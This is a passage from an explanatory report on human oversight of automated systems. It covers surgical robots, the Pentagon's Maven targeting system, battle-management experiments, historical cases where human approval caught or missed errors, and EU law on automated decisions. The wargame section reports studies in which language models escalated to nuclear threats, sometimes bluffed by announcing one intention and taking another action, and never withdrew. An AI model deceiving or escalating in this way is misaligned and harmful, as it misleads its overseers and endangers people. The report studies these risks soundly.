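| TSolution One | Software, using a plan that the surgeon lines up with the bone | Software, once the surgeon approves the plan | Robot | Surgeon, with no rush before cutting but quickly once it starts |
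| STAR | Robot | Robot, once a person approves the plan | Robot | Surgeon, with no rush before sewing but quickly once it starts |
| SRT-H | Robot | Robot, every 3 seconds | Robot, while people change tools | Research team, helped by the robot's slow speed |
| Rabbit robot | Robot and surgeon | Surgeon, by key press | Robot | Surgeon or automatic limits, during 15 to 34 seconds of robot control |
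| Suture follower | Robot and surgeon | Surgeon, by sewing the next stitch | Both | Surgeon, during a reach of about 7 seconds |
| Mouse-brain agent | Agent, with a vet watching | Agent, with a vet's approval for irreversible steps | Motorised rig | Vet, by cutting the power, or automatic limits |

A surgeon's right to take over at any moment protects the patient less if the robot moves fast. The rabbit robot could move at up to 50 millimetres a second. If the surgeon takes half a second to notice a mistake and react, an instrument at full speed will travel 25 millimetres before it stops, which is far enough to hit a neighbouring organ. At 5 millimetres a second it would travel 2.5 millimetres, but every movement would take ten times as long.

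The most useful human decisions therefore often come before the robot moves, when a surgeon can take time over a stitching plan or the position of the instruments. Once the robot is moving, simple automatic limits can react faster than a person, as they did with the fourth rabbit and the mouse. But they catch only the faults their designers thought of, while a surgeon might notice something unexpected.

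A longer operation is also riskier because the patient spends more time under anaesthetic. If a robot proves reliable at a step, a hospital will be tempted to speed that step up, which would leave the supervising surgeon less time to catch any remaining mistakes.

### What remains unproven in patients

Robots already perform some steps on human patients without a surgeon guiding each movement, including laser eye surgery, bone milling and water-jet removal of prostate tissue. The surgeon can approve the settings or plan for each in advance. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of the 49 cleared robots, though these included all three at level 3.

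There is much less evidence for robots that learn to operate on soft tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. The results so far come from animals, organs outside the body and silicone.

These settings leave out much of what makes surgery hard. SRT-H has not been tested on real bleeding or a breathing patient, although it coped with red dye that looked like blood. A diseased gallbladder may be stuck to the tissue around it, and a patient's duct and artery may not be in their usual places. Learned systems can also fail because of changes that would not affect a surgeon. When Wang and colleagues removed the blue cloth around their silicone pad, the best network's success rate dropped from 75% to 50%, and two of the others fell to 10%.

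More varied training may help. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added videos of real operations to demonstrations on artificial tissue, and their networks performed substantially better on real tissue and in unfamiliar scenes. SRT-H dates from 2025, and robots may improve quickly as researchers collect more recordings.

Showing that a robot is safe enough will take longer than showing that it can operate. Suppose surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A robot would have to complete about 1,000 operations without such an injury before researchers could be 95% confident that it did no worse. A trial could provide useful answers to smaller questions sooner, such as whether the robot's stitches leak less often.

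So far, machines have shown an advantage mainly in performing a step evenly and smoothly once someone has set it up. Surgeons are still needed to decide whether to operate, gain access to the right place, recognise unusual anatomy and deal with complications. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review, likewise finds that surgeons keep the main responsibility for planning, decisions during the operation and emergencies. Software may acquire the judgement needed for planning and for decisions during the operation, but emergencies also require a surgeon who has kept in practice.

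### Can a surgeon who operates less still take over?

All of these systems relied on people who could do the surgery themselves. The surgeon who finished the fourth rabbit's operation by hand did not need to relearn anything. Liang and colleagues planned to switch to conventional surgery if a pig's condition became unstable or the surgeon could no longer see well enough to continue safely. A surgeon who had mostly watched robots for five years might find it much harder to take over.

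Nobody seems to have tested whether surgeons lose skill after working with AI. Colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors do, but they measured how well doctors found growths. Taking over an operation from a robot also requires manual skill and knowing accurately what the robot has already done.

As in the industrial plants Bainbridge described, the surgeon is likely to take over when the work is hardest. If a robot completes 95% of the operations for a surgeon who now removes 200 gallbladders a year, the surgeon will do only ten, most of them difficult and already going wrong. The surgeon will also lose the routine practice of the other 190, which helped maintain speed and familiarity with normal anatomy.

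Some loss of skill could be acceptable if the robot is good enough. Suppose surgeons working by hand seriously harm 1% of patients, while a robot harms nobody in the 95% of operations it completes and hands the other 5% back to the surgeon. If the surgeon harms 10% of patients in those difficult cases, the overall rate is 0.5%, half the original. If lack of practice raises the surgeon's rate to 30%, the overall rate is 1.5%, higher than before the robot. The surgeon's skill matters less as the robot hands back fewer cases, but the surgeon also gets less practice.

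Hospitals could have surgeons do some operations by hand to stay in practice. If the robot is better, though, the patients in those operations get worse care for the benefit of future patients. Simulators avoid this problem, and some now reproduce the feel of tissue, but they may not fully prepare a surgeon for heavy bleeding in a real patient.

Using robots as assistants would keep the surgeon operating, but it could take practice away from junior staff. Wang and colleagues note that surgical assistants learn partly through simple jobs such as following a suture, and don't want robots to replace that training.

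Researchers could at least measure the problem in a simulator. They could make the simulated robot stop without warning while a vessel is bleeding, then time how long surgeons take to control the bleeding. If surgeons who mostly supervise did much worse than those who still operate every week, a hospital could not count on the supervising surgeons as a safeguard when the robot fails.

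## AI in military command: what it does and how it performs

A surgeon supervising a robot can watch it work and will usually see its mistakes. A commander who approves an air strike relies on sensors and staff reports instead, and may judge the result from pictures in the same software that proposed the target.

Armies use AI in two main ways. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without another human decision. Some missile defences can do this. A decision-support system only proposes targets or plans to a commander. Robert Work was deputy defense secretary when the Pentagon started its main AI project in 2017. He called robots at the front "autonomy on the move" and target-finding software "autonomy at rest", according to Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project (interview in Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*).

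Decision-support software in effect chooses the targets if the commander approves every proposal unread, so leaving the final decision to a person does not necessarily make it safer. Its errors can also spread further than a single drone's, because a wrong entry in a shared target database can mislead every unit that uses it.

### How Maven fits into the targeting cycle

The Pentagon's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The table follows a target through the cycle. Most of its details come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

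| Step | What happens | What Maven does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Drones, satellites and other sensors gather data | Takes in the feeds (179 sources at one command in 2024) |
| Fuse | Staff combine the data into one picture | Puts the sources on a single map |
| Nominate | Someone proposes a target | Draws yellow boxes around possible targets, for people to check |
| Prioritise | Staff rank the targets | Reportedly helps rank them, though accounts differ |
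| Match to a weapon | Staff choose an aircraft and weapon | Ranks the options by time, distance and fuel |
| Approve | A commander decides, with legal advice | Displays the information |
| Strike | A unit attacks | Sends the order from the same screen |
| Assess | Staff work out what the strike hit | Shows surveillance of the damage |

Much of this work used to pass from office to office. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes intelligence staff building a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. Specialists matched weapons to targets, a lawyer advised the commander, and planners and operations staff turned the result into orders for aircraft. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said people had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

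Manson found that the cycle used by Maven's developers involved a person at six points. When she reported on it in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

In exercises in those years, an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Each target got about a hundredth of the human working time, but much of the time cut was no longer needed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, 60 of the 2,000 people could do the same analysis. The corps used about 20, so on these rough figures people spent a third as long analysing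 each target as before. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the analysis the software can do reliably, which an exercise can't fully show.

Maven is now widely used. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine Corps command has had access since October 2026, and officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven has also spread to logistics and budgeting.

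### What the language models were for

Maven first used computer vision, which recognises objects in images, to find targets. The Pentagon later added a language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, the main benefits are that staff can question the system in ordinary language, including about possible courses of action, and that the model can look for patterns across thousands of detections. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards.

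Accounts conflict on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Forecast International says the model coordinated other parts of the system and did not directly recommend targets. Air Force Times reports the model ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Ranking matters because a commander with time to consider only 50 targets will probably consider the top 50 on the list.

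By September 2026, OpenAI's model had replaced Anthropic's in Maven, after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over its refusal to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). Officers who had learned where the old model tends to fail may have to learn the new one's weaknesses from scratch.

### Dogfights between pilots and software

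The clearest military win for a machine came in a game-like contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other, and the winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. If the program and the pilot had been evenly matched, the program would have won all five rounds only about 3% of the time.

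The contest suited the program, which had the other aircraft's exact position and speed. A real pilot has to judge these by eye or from sensors. The program also attacked head-on at close range, which pilots avoid in training because they could collide, so its opponent had little practice against the tactic.

DARPA then tested AI software in a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. The software flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A carried safety pilots, who did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won. The flights showed that software trained in simulation could control a fighter close to another aircraft, but not whether it was better than a pilot.

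Pilots also have to be willing to use such software. In another DARPA test, one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

### Battle managers against software

Battle managers decide which aircraft and weapons to send where. Since 2025 the US Air Force has compared them with software in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the first experiment, the software reportedly made decisions seven times faster.

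The DASH-2 experiment in summer 2025 tested software that helps crews choose a weapon for a known target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work unaided and then built the tools. Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. A Space Force general told The War Zone that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three.

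Some of the fast plans were unworkable. The general gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Henley reports that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

Checking plans can use up the time the software saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than people needed to write three. An officer who wants only one workable plan can stop at the first one found, which at 70% validity takes an average of 1.4 checks, or about three minutes. Software therefore saves more time when any workable plan will do than when the commander wants to compare them all. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, far more than a crew could read.

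In September 2025, DASH-3 set broader problems, such as planning an air strike or protecting a disabled ship. The results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* favour the software much more strongly.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Workable plans | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The comparison sets the best of several tools against people in general. A fairer one would use the typical tool or the best human crew. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports other caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing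 documents, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could use it.

The experiment also did little to test for the weakness that DASH-2 had exposed. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool that ignored cloud might therefore still have done well.

Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress. The result is good evidence that software can draft plans faster and more reliably than tired people working from new documents, but it doesn't show that software can run a battle. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

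### Language models in wargames

Responses to a crisis are harder to score than choices of weapon, so researchers have compared language models with people in wargames. In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), wrote more mildly that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on details of the scenario.

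The nearest comparison from 2026, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues), gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of MBA students in four simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students' choice about 17% to 33% of the time.

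By the second round, the models' choices hardly predicted the students' choices. This doesn't mean the models chose worse. Each role had only one group of students, so the study can't show how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

Payne had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The models sometimes bluffed. They often crossed the nuclear threshold, though all-out nuclear attack was rare, and none ever chose to give way or withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. No people played, so these results can't show whether human leaders would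 have been more restrained.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such behaviour is. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models. All five answers to the same question matched just 43% of the time, even though only the order of the options changed.

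A single wargame is an unreliable forecast, because a model that threatens a nuclear strike once may do something else when asked again. The tests also use general-purpose models, often without the documents, tools and instructions that a military version would have. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which ran similar simulations, says that its results don't prove how military versions will behave, but that the same risks could plausibly survive retraining. The models in the 2026 studies are also already several versions old.

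Wargames are more useful for finding weaknesses. If a wargame shows that a model's advice changes with the order of the options, an army can ask the question several times with the options in different orders and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning.

### Why nobody can keep score

A chess engine's strength is easy to measure because the engine can play thousands of games with undisputed results. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder it is to measure performance in military planning. The study gave 20 models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. The models had to write a mission analysis, which sets out the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for a good answer, and another language model checked the answers against them.

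The best model met 62% of them. Across all models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document and 33% for points a planner would have to infer. Most failures were omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent brief. The models also made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

It is unclear how good 62% is, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. Planners also disagreed on some of the marking. When four of them graded the same 190 items, they split two against two on 26. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

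The ranking also depends on how the test weighs mistakes against omissions. A model gains nine points for meeting a critical requirement and loses nine for a critical mistake. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but came fifth for covering what the experts wanted, so a commander who feared false claims much more than omissions might prefer it to the overall winner.

A military AI system's success rate last month may be a poor guide to its performance next month, because real wars offer few repetitions, no two are alike, and the enemy adapts. In Ukraine, when jamming cut the radio links to drones, engineers began flying them on fibre-optic cables. An army could likewise study which vehicles an opponent's software recognises and disguise its own, much as a program found the ring-shaped groups of stones that the Go program KataGo misjudged.

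Feedback is unreliable too. If nobody investigates who was inside a building, a strike on the wrong people may stay in the records as a success, and software that learns from those records will learn to treat similar strikes as successes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

Even perfect information about each strike would not show who was winning a war, because people disagree about what the war is for. By April 2026 American forces had hit about 12,000 targets in Iran, but Manson said they had not achieved the government's stated aims. Jim Mattis, a former defense secretary, said hitting targets was no substitute for strategy.

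### Does the faster side win?

Advocates of military AI argue that slower forces lose. If a missile launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, a crew that takes 16 minutes to choose a weapon will miss it. At an event described by Al-Monitor, Palantir argued that cutting the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Rivals are building similar systems, so an army that insists on slow review may face an opponent that doesn't.

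The argument often draws on the OODA loop of John Boyd, an American air force colonel. In the loop, a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. The popular lesson is to complete the loop faster than the enemy, but Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks this misreads Boyd. Boyd considered the crucial step to be orientation, or making sense of a situation using experience, culture and new information. Orientation shapes what people notice and which options they consider, so a commander who misunderstands the enemy gains little by acting sooner.

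Johnson concludes that AI cannot reliably do this part of the work and that its spread makes human judgement more important. The first claim is now partly out of date, since language models can read a whole file and forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. MA-Bench gives some support to a narrower version of the claim, because the models were much weaker at inference than at repeating facts. However, human planners might show the same pattern.

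Speed can be decisive against an incoming missile or a launcher about to move, but a building that has stood in one place for years will usually still be there after another hour of checking. Target production also may not have limited the pace of the campaign in Iran. Maven could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, while Al-Monitor reports that American strikes settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. If those figures count comparable things, staff could have spent longer on each target without slowing the campaign.

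Critics can overstate the time pressure as well. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision. That would be true if one person made all the decisions in turn. Fifty teams working at once would have 72 minutes for each decision, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The hours qualified people spend on each target would be a better measure.

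The same article distinguishes between whether a force could lawfully strike and whether it should. In its example, an enemy commander is about to leave a compound, perhaps for good. He is a lawful target, but he is also in secret ceasefire talks that a strike would almost certainly end. Faster software can help find him and choose a weapon, but someone still has to decide whether killing him matters more than the talks.

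The article accepts that armies can't keep reviewing strikes as they do now at machine speed. It suggests strengthening the review with a second AI program that looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each proposed strike. It could work as fast as the first program and wouldn't get tired. It would help most if it used different information, because two programs that rely on the same outdated map will both miss that a barracks has become a school.

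## What human approval caught and missed in war

In February 2026, after several stages of human review, American missiles hit an Iranian school that US records still listed as a military site. In other cases, going back to the Cold War, one person's doubts were enough to stop a mistake.

### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when its computers showed an American missile launch, then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable.

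Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Operators watching the satellite pictures could not see a launch, but the pictures were hard to read. Ground radar could not confirm an attack until missiles came over the horizon. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later said the odds of a real attack had seemed about 50-50. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the warning.

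Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people sometimes credit Petrov with saving the world. But he could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a five-missile attack. His reasoning also depended on the kind of error the computers made. If they had shown 500 missiles, he would have lost one of his best reasons for doubt.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

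On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian fighters.

The correct altitude was available on consoles in the same room, but the large screens in front of the captain did not show it. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and its pilots did not answer radio warnings. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The US Navy's investigators, who compared the recorded data with the crew's accounts, blamed stress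 and the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected.

Trusting the machine more would have saved the airliner, but holding fire could also be fatal. A year earlier, the frigate USS Stark had not fired on an approaching Iraqi jet, which hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

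The crew had very little to check the classification against. The battery had no working link to the wider air picture, and it received no friendly identification signal from the Tornado, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. A British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, that the software's definition of such a missile was too broad, and that training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Ten days later a Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

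In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, said that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also judged that Patriots had hit at least eight of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged. A crew that always waited for confirmation would not have shot down the Tornado, but it might have let some of those missiles through.

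### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. By their account, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point it had marked about 37,000. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Keating cites the outlet's description of the officers as a "rubber stamp" and also cites an error rate as high as 10%.

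That error rate reportedly came from the army's own check of several hundred names. If it held for all 37,000, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking the target's sex would catch such an error only if the person was a woman. The 10% doesn't include bystanders. The same report said the army had at times accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or roughly three weeks for 100 officers working 60 hours a week. That workload would be heavy but possible for an army at war.

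The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and no outside body has published an audit that could settle the dispute.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

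The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and US records still labelled it a military facility. Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry in an investigation that the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image showed a soccer pitch and play markings.

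An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) reports that a former defence official warned against assuming that Maven had nominated the site, which had probably been on target lists for years.

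In September, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the wrongly labelled site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. These accounts can all be true. People created and kept the wrong label, and Maven apparently helped move the site from a long list to a short one. It is unclear whether Maven first proposed the school, or whether staff would have left it off the list without Maven.

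The target then went through further human review. Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

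But some software did warn that the intelligence was old. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old information, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. If so, commanders overrode a correct warning from a machine. The warning may not have been very informative, since much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old and the same alert could have applied to many of them. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, and had not reached every fixed site before the strikes began.

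Central Command also had a team for preventing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. The Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

Central Command has since changed its procedures. Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says Central Command also added public data on where civilians are. The public data may matter more, because it does not depend on the old records. Some defence officials and experts still privately think another such strike is likely.

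The military may have been slow to learn from its own inquiry. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, as of early July, Central Command had not ordered the full intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike, and that only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from their interviews. An official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual review.

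### Was there time to check 1,000 targets?

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The critics' figure of 86 seconds per target assumes a single reviewer. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 person-hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 people. Spending five minutes looking up each site on public maps and websites would take about 83 person-hours, which seven people could do in a day.

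Albergotti reports that Central Command spent decades before the war compiling its target list, and that reviewers normally check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Trump administration's demand for a massive opening attack left less time for the final checks, but the walls around the school had been visible for nine years.

Skilled reviewers may have been in shorter supply than time. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, said that even in 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs, according to The Decoder. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check information outside the database.

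### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story based on four anonymous sources.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

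The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer might well question a chatbot's answer, but the same claim in an official format looks like the work of a trained analyst who has checked the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some intelligence officers have always accepted their sources without question, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

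Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

Human review caught the false report, but very late, and nobody has explained publicly why officials checked it again. If a rule required that check before any boarding, the military has a useful safeguard, but if it happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report might be missed.

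### Information, time and the power to refuse

| Case | Information to check against | Time | Power to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Knowledge of the system's faults and of how a real attack would look | A few minutes | Could report a false alarm | False warning rejected |
| Vincennes | Correct altitude on nearby consoles | Under four minutes | Captain could hold fire | Airliner shot down |
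| Patriot and Tornado | Almost none | About one minute | Crew could hold fire, at risk to themselves | Friendly jet shot down |
| Lavender | Reportedly little beyond the target's sex | Reportedly 20 seconds | Officers could reject a name | Disputed |
| Minab | Satellite images and public web pages | Days, after years on a list | Commanders could remove a target | School hit |
| Chinese ship | Unknown | Enough to re-examine the report | Officials could call off the boarding | Boarding stopped |

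In the Minab case, the analyst who noticed the changes had the right information but no working way to get it to the people choosing targets. The commanders could have removed the school from the list but relied on the wrong record. On the Vincennes, the correct information and the power to act on it were in the same room, but under pressure the crew still failed to use it.

Adding reviewers does not help much if they all rely on the same source. Suppose five people review each target and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, only about one wrong target in 3,000 gets past all five. But if all five trust the same database entry, they may all miss the same error, and the last four reviews then increase confidence in the target without catching the mistake.

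People can share a mistaken belief without any AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine gunners reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants a person to make the decision in close combat, where context and intent are hard to judge.

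A person outside the group making a mistake may be better placed to notice it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and hit one. The first clear warning from outside the ship came when a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group saw friendly markings on a supposed anti-ship missile, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

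The formal power to refuse isn't necessarily safe to use. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork from that night. Cohen reports that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted the president's claims. Analysts who saw that may hesitate to give commanders unwelcome news.

### The cases nobody reports

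These incidents cannot show how often human approval works. Journalists and investigators look into disasters, and occasionally someone becomes famous for rejecting a machine's output, but routine corrections, such as a lawyer removing a clinic from a target list, do not make the news.

Suppose one army's reviewers see 500 wrong targets and reject 450, a catch rate of 90%. The other 50 lead to strikes, and reporters uncover five of them. A second army's reviewers reject only 50 of 500, a catch rate of 10%. Reporters have less access there and also uncover five, so the public sees the same number of failures from both armies.

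Harmful overrides are even harder to see. If an officer wrongly rejects a real missile launcher as a target and the launcher kills people the next day, few outsiders will connect the two events. If Petrov had dismissed a real attack for the same reasons, nobody would now cite him in support of human oversight.

Studying many strikes together helps with part of this problem. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced it, which is evidence against claims that AI had made those strikes more precise. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the timing alone cannot show that AI caused the increase. The study also doesn't show how many bad targets people rejected.

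Armies could answer that question from their own records. Central Command, for example, could publish how many targets people removed before a strike, how many targets Maven's new check flagged, and how many of those flags were correct. So far, the main public evidence that the check works comes from an anonymous source, who told Bloomberg that it had caught some anomalies.

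## What the law demands of the human decision-maker, and who answers for errors

Laws on human oversight mostly describe what a reviewer must know and be free to do. None of the main rules in Europe or the United States sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation may be able to comply even if its reviewers catch very few.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

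A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying an employee to click "approve" on everything. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 that this would not work, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions (The National Law Review). But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

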